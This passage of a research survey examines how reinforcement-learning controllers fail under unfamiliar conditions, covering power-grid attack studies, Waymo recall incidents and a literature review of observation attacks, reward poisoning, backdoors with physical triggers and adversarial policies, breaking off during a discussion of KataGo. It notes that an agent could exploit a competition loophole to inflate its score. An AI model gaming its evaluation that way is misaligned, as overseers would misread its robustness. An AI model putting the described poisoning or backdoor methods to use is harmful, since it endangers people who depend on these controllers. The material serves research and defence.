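An attacker may also leave the lines intact and change only the measurements that reach the controller. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, tested this on controllers that regulate voltage and power flows. The attacker could not see inside the controller but could send it inputs, observe its outputs, and change the measurements by up to 5%. On a simulated 39-bus grid, the attack lowered one learned controller's average reward from −2.9 to −15.4 and another's from −1.4 to −8.2. The reward of a conventional controller, which calculated its actions from an approximate model of the grid, fell only from −1.4 to −2.4.

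The learned controllers did much worse than the conventional controller, even though both received bad data, because they reacted far more strongly to small errors. In the same study, an attack on a learned controller that switches lines and splits substations reduced its reward by more than 75%. But that controller was already weak, lasting only about 18 steps on average without any attack.

*Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control* (Wan, Zeng and Sun, 2022) studied a learned controller that sheds load when the voltage is too low after a fault. The attacker falsified the controller's readings so that it would shed nothing. On a simulated 39-bus grid, the paper's measure of poor voltage recovery rose from 0.7% without an attack to between 27% and 39%, depending on the attack method. General-purpose attacks that didn't specifically aim to prevent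 load shedding raised it only to 0.9%. The strongest results assume that the attacker knows the controller's neural network. Two defences, which altered the most recent readings using older ones, reduced the measure to between 0.7% and 18%.

Unlike in the Spanish blackout, shedding load was the right response here, but false readings stopped the controller from doing it.

AI4REALNET's own test gives a more mixed result. Tjhay and colleagues falsified the inputs of an existing Grid2Op agent on the 14-bus grid. The agent's total reward and survival time mostly stayed above 90% of normal under random errors, missing readings, and an attack that changed every reading by up to 10% at every step. But an attacking program that learned when to strike and which readings to change pushed both measures below 30%. As with the line cuts, an agent that copes with random disturbances may still fail against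 a trained attacker.

### Newer agents

Newer agents outperform those of 2020. In August 2026, Zetto and colleagues published results for an agent modelled on AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. The new agent simulates sequences of actions before choosing one, instead of reacting directly to the current state. In four-week runs on the 14-bus grid, it kept the power on for 98.43% of the steps. A strong agent without this kind of search, taken from the survey by van der Sar and colleagues, reached 91.8%, and doing nothing reached 10.5%.

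Zetto and colleagues describe no attacker in their tests, so this figure should be compared with the undisturbed results from 2021 rather than the results under attack. Their search did almost as well without guidance from a learned policy or value estimate, reaching 7,220 steps compared with 7,250 with guidance. They conclude that "pure reinforcement learning is not sufficient" and suggest that much of the skill may come from the search and from rules based on the grid's physics.

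*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, November 2026) supports that suggestion, this time on a grid under attack. Its controller, entered in that year's AI4REALNET competition, has no learned decision rule. It generates a set of candidate actions, simulates each for the next ten minutes, and picks the one with the best predicted result. The test grid had 118 buses and 186 lines, and an opponent in each of its three regions tried to cut a line about every 32 hours. The controller kept the power on for the full week in 189 of 208 final test scenarios.

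Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried adding learned parts to earlier versions. One proposed extra actions, but any gain was too small to detect. Another ranked the candidates and at best matched the hand-written ranking. A learned policy that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. They limit their conclusion to the models they tried, but it means that anyone proposing reinforcement learning currently has to show that it improves on a good search program.

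Part of the controller's success comes from a loophole. Under the competition's rules, the opponent cancels an attack if any attackable line in its region is already disconnected. The controller therefore switches off one chosen line in each region, which reduced attacks from 2,378 to 62 over 764 simulated weeks. A real attacker would cut another line, leaving the grid without two. The rule also penalises the sensible step of reconnecting lines. A program that only reconnected lines completed 92 of the 764 weeks, fewer than the 152 completed by a program that did nothing, because each reconnection allowed the next attack.

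But the trick explains only a small part of the result. The controller completed 706 of the 764 weeks with it and 679 without it, while facing about three attacks a week. Krame Kadurha and colleagues found the loophole by reading the rules and reported it. A learned agent rewarded for survival could find it by trial and error, and its developers might then mistake its high score for robustness.

Several other recent studies use an opponent much weaker than the one from 2021. The opponent in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), for example, cuts a random line from a fixed list and waits before cutting another, and each cut line reconnects automatically. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) includes a harder setting on the 118-bus grid, where the opponent can cut up to three lines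 at once, one in each area.

Some results with random opponents are encouraging. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that agents lasted longer under random line cuts if their training also rewarded them for switching less often and staying close to the normal network layout. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) found that training with an opponent lowered the reward but made it vary less between training runs, and took this as a sign of more robust policies. However, smaller variation shows only that the training is repeatable, and the resulting policies could still all handle unfamiliar cuts badly.

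### A test from the operator's side

The most favourable evidence comes from a study that the New England grid operator helped carry out. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a voltage controller on the operator's grid model, simplified to about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches. They trained it with 20 selected outages of one or two components, then tested it in 5,000 scenarios covering ten outages not used in training, and it corrected the voltage in a single step every time.

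Shi and colleagues also trained controllers on a model of a 200-bus grid with random errors of up to 20% in the electrical properties of every line, then tested them in simulation on the correct model. The controllers still performed close to the best possible level. This is direct evidence that a learned controller can work despite some mismatch between simulator and grid.

All the tests took place in simulation, although the title refers to "real-world power systems". The task was also easier than in the competitions. The controller had to bring voltages back into range once, whereas a competition agent has to keep a grid running for days while its earlier decisions limit its later ones. The researchers chose the outages themselves rather than having an attacker search for the worst ones. The study still shows that a controller trained on some line outages can handle similar ones on a detailed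 grid model.

Fuxjäger and colleagues had an agent plan a day's switching from a forecast, then made the forecast wrong by changing the wind power by 10% everywhere, or by 25% in opposite directions in the east and west. More than 75% of the planned actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a small share made it much worse, causing overloads they call potentially disastrous. An average over all the actions would look good and hide these few, which are the ones that matter for safety.

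### What the simulated grids leave out

The simulated grids in the 2021 experiment were probably more fragile than a well-run real one. Pan and colleagues found that cutting certain lines blacked out the grid at once, and removed those lines from the attacker's list. A grid with such lines does not meet the N-1 criterion, so an agent in a real control room would probably start from a safer position. But it would also have to keep the grid within the criterion, which many of its cheap arrangements might break.

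The attacker could cut only about a sixth of the lines, excluding those whose loss would do the most damage, which makes the agents' results look better. The frequency of the cuts has the opposite effect. The attacker made one cut every 50 steps, or almost six a day, while the study of agents with several objectives describes up to four a day as "highly frequent". But on the larger grid most runs ended after the first few cuts, so less frequent cuts would mainly have delayed the blackouts.

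Grid2Op also advances in five-minute steps. That suits overloaded lines, which heat up gradually, but the whole Iberian cascade took 84 seconds and would fit inside one step. Doing well in these competitions shows that an agent can manage congestion, but not that it can stop a fast voltage collapse. The tests of voltage controllers in New England don't show this either, because those controllers were correcting settled voltages rather than responding to a cascade.

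None of these experiments included a human operator. In one example from Pan and colleagues, a second line overloaded one step after the attack, and the grid became unstable about five steps later. In that time, almost half an hour, a dispatcher might have redispatched generators or rejected the agent's next move. The reported survival times may therefore understate how long the grid would survive if the agent only advised. False readings are harder for a person to catch, because the dispatcher's screen may show the same wrong numbers the agent received.

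## What went wrong when driverless cars met unfamiliar conditions?

The grid experiments took place in simulators, so nobody lost power, but driverless taxis make their mistakes on public roads with passengers aboard. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, trains its cars' software partly by reinforcement learning. US manufacturers have to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Waymo filed at least five such reports between December 2025 and November 2026.

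### How Waymo trains its driver

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a company post from December 2025, describes three programs. The Driver chooses the car's path, the Simulator generates artificial traffic for it to practise in, and the Critic rates its driving. All three derive from one large neural network. Part of this network combines camera, radar and lidar readings (lidar measures distances with laser light) so that the car can react quickly. Another part, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets rare scenes, such as a vehicle on fire on the road. The network then predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car. The full-size programs are too big to run on a car, so Waymo trains smaller networks to reproduce their behaviour. It installs these in the car with separate software that checks each proposed path.

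Waymo uses reinforcement learning in what it calls its inner loop, where the Driver acts in simulated traffic and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. In the notation of a Markov decision process, the Simulator supplies the transition probabilities $P$, and the Critic helps supply the reward $r$. In the post, Waymo doesn't list the rewards or say how much of the Driver's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning and how much from examples of good driving.

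An outer loop uses trips on real roads. The Critic flags poor driving, and Waymo generates better alternatives to serve as training data. Waymo then tests the improved Driver in the Simulator and installs it in the cars once an internal safety review finds no unreasonable risk. This directly addresses distribution shift, because the real trips contain situations that the Simulator lacked. Waymo says that no amount of simulation or supervised test driving can reproduce the range of situations its cars meet on their own, so it accepts that conditions in service will differ from those in training.

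But the outer loop can correct a mistake only after a car has made it, and only if the Critic flags it. The network shared by all three programs, which Waymo presents as a strength, could also give them the same blind spots. If the network misclassified deep water as a wet road, the Simulator might never produce a realistic flood, and the Critic might not flag driving into one as a mistake.

Waymo's description applies only to Waymo. Researchers at the British company Wayve reported in 2018 that a car had learned to follow a lane on a real road by being rewarded for the distance it drove before the safety driver stepped in. But that experiment involved a simple task and is weak evidence of how today's commercial systems learn.

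### Hazards the system did not recognise

The best-known accident of this kind predates Waymo's current methods. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

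The software calculated that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited one second, a delay Uber had built in to prevent needless braking after false alarms. The car hit the pedestrian at about 39 mph. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road, as she had been looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures. Uber later removed the delay. Much of this failure came from choices that engineers had written into the software, and the NTSB did not attribute any of it to reinforcement learning in its findings.

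In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past signs marking planned closures of freeway ramps in Phoenix and entered construction zones, according to Waymo's own account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which NHTSA published. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' ability to detect such closures.

A system can also lose track of something it has already recognised. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one Waymo car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection until something temporarily hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November and filed a recall two weeks later. A human driver would remember the officer, but the software can do so only if the state it acts on includes the hidden officer's last instruction.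 Waymo has not said whether its software lost this information or kept it and drew the wrong conclusion.

### Hazards recognised but wrongly weighed

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but drove into it. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) gives the location and reports that nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, with software dating back to March 2022.

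The car had detected the water, so better perception alone would not have been enough. On the day of the incident, Waymo first stopped its cars from using faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, rather than changing how they respond to water. This narrowed their operational design domain, the declared conditions (roads, weather, speeds) in which an automated vehicle is meant to operate. The restriction is sensible and took effect quickly, but it depends on forecasts and maps, which can't predict flooding from a burst water main. Three weeks later, in a letter titled *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development.

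On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo told NHTSA that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. In June, Waymo began installing new software that was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car if it might already be inside one.

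The school-bus fault has the clearest explanation. US drivers have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars did stop, but they also had a feature meant to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. This software sometimes treated a car waiting for a bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on, according to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

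NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes one such incident in Atlanta on 22 September. The car came out of a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus while students were getting off. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and recalled them in December.

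The feature for priority vehicles had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour. It became dangerous when another part of the software began to send it different predictions. This resembles a distribution shift inside the car, since the roads and buses had not changed. The failure also suggests that testing each part separately would not have been enough. Waymo tests new versions in simulation before release, but those tests evidently missed this interaction.

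In their gridworld experiments, Leike and colleagues distinguished a wrong objective from a right one that a program fails to achieve in new conditions. Real incidents can be hard to sort this way. Suppose a simulator contains puddles but no deep floods, and penalises stopping in a fast lane because the car behind might not stop in time. A car trained there would learn to slow down and drive through water. If the penalty for stopping is reasonable, the solution is to add floods to the simulator. If the penalty is far too high, adding floods might change very little. To an observer, either fault would look like the one in San Antonio.

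### When the fallback fails

A common safeguard is to let the software request help from a person. Waymo's remote workers answer a question or recommend an action without steering the car, and the car normally proceeds on that advice.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars correctly treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a surge of requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for an answer on already congested streets.

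Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that tow-truck operators spent hours removing Waymo cars. San Francisco's mayor said the city had heard that cars were blocking emergency vehicles, and that he had called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the following afternoon.

A system like this can work well for years and then fail within an hour if a modest rise in requests exceeds what its remote workers can handle. Suppose five workers each need half a minute per request, so that together they can answer ten a minute. They can keep up with eight requests a minute, but at twelve the queue grows by two a minute, and after an hour 120 cars are waiting about 12 minutes each.

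The requests also had a common cause. On a normal day, cars run into difficulty largely independently, so a small team can serve a large fleet, but a power cut puts many cars in difficulty at once. REE's list of twelve failures in the Spanish blackout did not account for this kind of dependence either.

Others had already suggested causes by the time Waymo gave its explanation, three days after the outage. Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected every action the remote workers suggested, or that the company might have managed its queue of requests badly. He also noticed that some of the stranded cars were blocking each other, so the order in which workers helped them may have mattered. Waymo's account supports the queue explanation but doesn't rule out that the other causes contributed.

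The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the cars could handle a dark signal, but the figure doesn't measure how many cars got stuck or for how long. Waymo said that its confirmation rules dated from the cautious early days of its service, and that it would give its cars information about regional outages so they could cross more decisively. Fewer confirmation requests should shorten the queue, but the software will also make more of these decisions unchecked.

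A remote worker can also give the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, says the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms without hurting anyone. It might have stayed stopped if the worker had not given the wrong answer.

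The worst of these cases involved an automatic fallback manoeuvre. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. According to Cruise's recall report to NHTSA, the software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull the car over out of traffic. The car dragged her about 20 feet and injured her severely. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.

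The car pulled over, which is a reasonable response to a scrape along the side, but this was a different kind of accident. Similarly, Spain's load shedding responded to a falling frequency when the underlying problem was high voltage. A fallback is itself a policy that depends on the car's observations, and those are least reliable when something unusual has just happened.

### Repairs that did not generalise

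Waymo has now tried several times to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes. The following dates come from its June recall report, and from accounts of its November recall by Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars enter planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes. |
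| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day. |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software in 3,871 recalled vehicles. Freeway driving begins to resume on 25 June. |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more incidents involve closed lanes. On 6 November Waymo updates the software to reduce its cars' exposure to such lanes. |
| 9 November | Three cars enter freeway lanes that cones marked as closed for construction. |
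| 11 November | California bars Waymo's cars from its freeways. |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 vehicles, with no final remedy yet. |

A spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told KQED that the latest incidents followed corrective actions taken after the 18 May incidents (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). In another incident that contributed to the ban, a Waymo car briefly used the shoulder of Highway 280 as it tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

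The June repair did not cover every kind of closed lane, though it may have made entries into them rarer. Waymo's June report lists 13 such entries over 38 days in spring, and the November recall lists 11 over 40 days in autumn. The counts are similar, but the cars may have driven many more freeway miles in autumn, especially since Waymo restricted freeway trips for part of the spring. The November recall also covers a newer generation of Waymo's system that the June recall did not. A fair comparison would need the number of closed lanes that the cars encountered and avoided in each period.

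Waymo treats these recalls as a normal part of development. In June it told TechCrunch that it had found "an area of improvement", according to The American Bazaar (2026). In November it attributed the closed-lane entries to unusual circumstances and stressed that they had caused no collisions or injuries. It also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. It told Paoletto (2026) that it was working with the California authorities to resume (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

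It is harder to judge whether the school-bus repair worked. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the repair. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) adds that school authorities recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car drove on while a student was crossing the street.

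Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but that doesn't prove the fix failed. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while NHTSA's earlier investigation stayed open for almost a year after the fix. More incidents could therefore have occurred after the fix even if they had become much less frequent. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total is hidden in the public filing, so outsiders can't calculate a rate.

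Some of the later incidents may also have had other causes. In the Austin case of January 2026, the car passed the bus after a remote worker's mistake, whereas the November 2025 update dealt with cars that classified themselves as blocking the bus. The update may therefore have worked as intended without solving the wider problem.

When Waymo announced the recall in December 2025, it said that its recent software changes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service around schools, despite a request from Texas authorities (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Waymo now says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and pursues it, so the lack of citations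 is weaker evidence than a count of every encounter with a stopped bus.

### What the recall reports leave out

Waymo left the "Description of the cause" field blank in its recall reports to NHTSA on the school buses, the flood and the construction zones. It gives some explanation elsewhere in the reports, but never says whether the faulty part was a neural network or a rule that an engineer wrote. If it was a network, Waymo doesn't say whether the error came from reinforcement learning, imitation of recorded driving or some other method.

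The school-bus report comes closest, because it mentions the new prediction method. Waymo's post describes a neural network that predicts the behaviour of other road users, so this method was probably learned. The feature for priority vehicles could have been a written rule, a learned preference or a mixture. Waymo also doesn't say in the post which of these methods were already in the August 2025 software.

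Someone who doesn't know which kind of part failed can't tell how far a successful test of the repair will carry over to other situations. If a written rule failed, an engineer can change it and check which decisions the change affects. Changing a reward means training the policy again, which may alter its behaviour in situations unrelated to school buses. If the policy learned by imitation, the remedy might be more examples of cars waiting for buses, and these could easily leave out an unusual street layout.

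The recalls therefore document failures of whole systems made up of neural networks, written rules, maps, remote workers and company decisions about where cars may drive. They are strong evidence that such systems need to be robust, but they can't show that reinforcement learning caused the errors or that a system without it would have done better.

### Familiar conditions for a human driver

Most experienced drivers have seen traffic cones, a broken signal, a police officer directing traffic and a flooded road. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, said of the San Francisco outage, "This is not an edge case", and pointed out to Axios that California often loses power. A common road condition can still be unfamiliar to a controller if the controller's training included few examples of it or presented it in a different form.

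Human drivers don't always respond correctly either. Five of them passed the same bus in Austin in January, three before the Waymo car had sent its question. Before deciding on the December recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses. The company maintains that its cars cause far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That could be true even if the cars handle closed lanes badly, because closed lanes make up very little of the millions of miles being averaged.

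However, cars in a driverless fleet can repeat the same mistake because they share software. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next will probably read it correctly. Seven Waymo cars running the same generation of software entered closed lanes on the same day. In October 2025, NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week. At that rate, a situation that arises once in a million miles comes up about twice a week. The agency concluded that incidents like the one in Atlanta had probably happened before.

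Shared software also makes corrections faster. Waymo updated every car affected by the school-bus fault within 12 days of starting the rollout, and no road authority could retrain thousands of human drivers in that time. But Waymo finished the update eight weeks after the first known incident, and cars with the fault kept driving on children's routes in the meantime.

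## How can an adversary deceive a controller trained by reinforcement learning?

Nobody set out to trick the Waymo cars that drove into floodwater and closed lanes. An adversary would look for such weaknesses on purpose.

The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the policy itself as a target for attack, besides the parts of the loop that accidents can also disturb. Someone who cuts a power line attacks the environment, so the grid is weaker afterwards and the controller can detect that the line is gone. An adversary can instead deceive the controller by falsifying its readings, tampering with its training or behaving strangely in front of it. The controller may then choose badly even when the physical situation is one it could easily handle.

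### Falsified observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define the observation attack formally. At step $t$ the system is in a true state $s_t$. The adversary shows the policy a false state $\hat{s}_t$ instead. The policy chooses its action $a_t$ from the false state, but the physical system responds from the true one:

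$$\|\hat{s}_t - s_t\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(s_t, a_t, \cdot)$$

The first condition lets the adversary change every reading at once, but none by more than $\varepsilon$ from its true value. Within that limit, it picks the false states that give the policy the lowest expected return.

A policy that is robust in Grand-Clément's game against "Nature" has no guarantee against an observation attack. In the game, the transition probabilities $P$ change but the controller sees the true state, whereas in an observation attack $P$ stays the same and the controller sees a false state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing the two. In the transmission line example, a controller that allows for fault rates of up to 3% could still overload the line if somebody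 falsified the reading of the power already flowing through it.

The attack also changes which policies are good. Zhang and colleagues constructed a three-state problem in which the adversary can make the policy that is best without an attack take the wrong action every time, so that it receives no reward. A policy that acts at random still receives some reward, because its actions don't depend on what it observes. They also proved that, under the strongest adversary, sometimes no policy is best in every state. A designer may then have to decide which states matter most.

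### Why small errors can add up

A controller's errors can accumulate because each action helps determine the next state, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't affect the next. Suppose false readings shift a car sideways by 1 cm at each of 100 steps. Random shifts to the left and right would largely cancel, typically leaving the car about 10 cm out of place, but an adversary who made every shift go left would move it a metre.

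A car that could still see the lane markings would steer back long before then. To keep the car drifting, the adversary also has to hide the drift, and $\varepsilon$ limits how much it can hide, so small errors don't always compound.

Zhang and colleagues derived an upper limit on the damage. Let $D$ be the largest change that the permitted false readings can make to the policy's action probabilities (measured as total variation distance), and let $r_{\max}$ be the size of the largest reward or penalty in one step. The loss in expected return is then at most

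$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] r_{\max}\, D$$

The square appears because a longer horizon gives the adversary more steps at which to cause a wrong action, and gives each wrong action more later steps to affect. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the coefficient of $r_{\max} D$ is 182. At $\gamma = 0.99$, where rewards about ten times further away still count, it is about 19,800.

The actual loss may be far below this ceiling. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula is informative only if false readings change the action probabilities by less than about 1%. Above that, the ceiling exceeds the largest possible loss.

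### Random errors are a weak test

Small changes to the screen image can make a trained controller play Atari video games badly. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) reports this for four games, and adds that a change designed against one policy also interfered with other policies for the same task. Kos (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found that changes chosen to mislead the controller were about ten times as effective as random noise.

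Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in simulated robots that learned to move. The table gives average rewards over 50 runs, with the same limit on the random and the chosen errors:

| Simulated robot | No attack | Random errors | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Two-legged walker | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |

As with the false readings given to a grid agent, random errors alone would not have revealed the weakness. Random noise seldom contains the combination of errors that does the most harm, and when it does, the noise at the next step will probably push the other way.

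These attackers knew the victim's neural network. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker needs that knowledge. Their attacker had only a similar environment to practise in and recordings of safe driving. It used these to build its own models of the task, then used the models to choose misleading readings.

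The target was a small wheeled robot that drove around an indoor track using a camera and measurements of its speed and turning rate. Under attack, it left the track in 17 of 19 runs and lasted a median of 93 steps out of 300. It never left the track in 20 runs without an attack, or in five runs with random errors of the same maximum size. Five runs are few, but another test with larger errors had a similar result. An attacker that, unlike the first, knew the network drove the robot off the track in all nine runs, while random errors never did.

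In simulation, recordings of a different controller doing the same task worked about as well as recordings of the controller under attack. A company that keeps its network secret but publishes driving data may therefore still help an attacker.

The experiment assumes that the adversary has already broken into the software between the camera and the controller. Fan and colleagues did not try to fool the camera from outside. That would be harder because the false image would have to keep working as the angle and light changed.

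Their simulations also show that the reward can be a poor warning sign. On a simulated road, the strongest attack lowered the average reward only from 256.5 to 246.7, but it raised the number of steps above the speed limit from almost none to about 12 per run.

### Tampering with training

An adversary with access to the training process can train the controller to make a mistake later, for example by falsifying rewards. On the transmission line with a true fault rate of 3%, running near the limit loses 5.3 on average and redispatching earns 4. An adversary who reports −10 after every redispatch teaches the controller to run the line near its limit. The adversary has to falsify fewer rewards as the controller learns to redispatch less often, and none once it stops redispatching.

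*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) works out when an adversary can make a learner adopt a chosen policy without falsifying rewards throughout training. It studies problems in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of features of each state and action. The adversary needs false rewards that make its chosen policy look strictly best without changing any reward that policy earns. If no such rewards exist, it has to keep falsifying for as long as training lasts, even against a learner with no special defence. This can happen when actions share features, so that the adversary can't make redispatching look worse without also changing how the risky action looks. The result may not hold for a real task that the linear model only approximates.

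Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, had already found a similar limit for Q-learning, a standard training method. If the false costs stay close enough to the true ones, the adversary can never obtain the policy it wants. They also classified adversaries by how much they know, from an "omniscient" one that knows every true cost and transition probability to a "blind" one that knows nothing.

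A controller with a backdoor behaves normally until it observes a particular signal, called the trigger. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) altered 5% of the training steps to plant a backdoor in a small robot that navigated by camera and lidar. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor. With the patch in place, the real robot carried out the adversary's chosen action, such as turning or driving at an obstacle, in 83.5% of trials. Without it, the robot reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a robot trained without tampering.

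An ordinary acceptance test could easily miss that two-point difference, and no number of trials without the patch would reveal the trigger. The trigger can also be a sequence of moves by another agent rather than an object, according to the review of earlier work in *Plan2Cleanse* (2026).

Retraining may not remove a trigger. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) used a flawed software component to plant one in agents that play Atari games, and it survived full retraining. They planted another by altering a trained network, without access to the training data.

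### Opponents that behave strangely

An adversary who can't access a car's software or training data can still change what the car observes by walking or driving in front of it. An adversarial policy is behaviour by another agent, chosen to cause the controller to make mistakes without tampering with its inputs directly.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries for games between simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid blocker tries to stop a humanoid runner from crossing a finish line. The runner had trained for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The new blocker could learn from the runner's actions but had no access to the runner's network.

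The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal one. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker by replacing the runner's readings of its position with fixed, ordinary values. The runner won 99% of games against the same adversarial blocker. Against a normal blocker, its losses rose from 47% of games to 78%. The runner therefore needed this information in ordinary games, but the adversary used the same information to defeat it.

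Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to win this game, as a blocker that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time. But in a penalty shootout, such opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour can sometimes defeat a controller even when nobody designed it to.

The attack worked less well against some victims and with some types of robot. In a sumo game, where a player who falls loses at once, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, less than ordinary opponents did. It performed poorly when both players were four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the number of readings that the adversary controls, which was 15 for the four-legged robots and 24 for the humanoids. That explanation is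 plausible, but four-legged robots are also harder to topple.

They also retrained the runner against the strange blocker, whose win rate dropped to about 10%. When they repeated the attack on the retrained runner, a new blocker won at least as often as the old one had. It won by lying down and tripping the runner, so the retraining may have protected against confusion but not against a physical obstacle.

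### A test on superhuman Go programs

These robots were not very good at their games, and their weaknesses might have disappeared with more skill. Go is a strong test of that idea because the best programs have long surpassed every human. Two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest openly available program at the time of these experiments, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. It plays better when it examines more positions before each move.

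In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained attackers against a frozen KataGo network. An attacker could make only legal moves but could query the network about any position. The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick with a simple rule and repeated the training.

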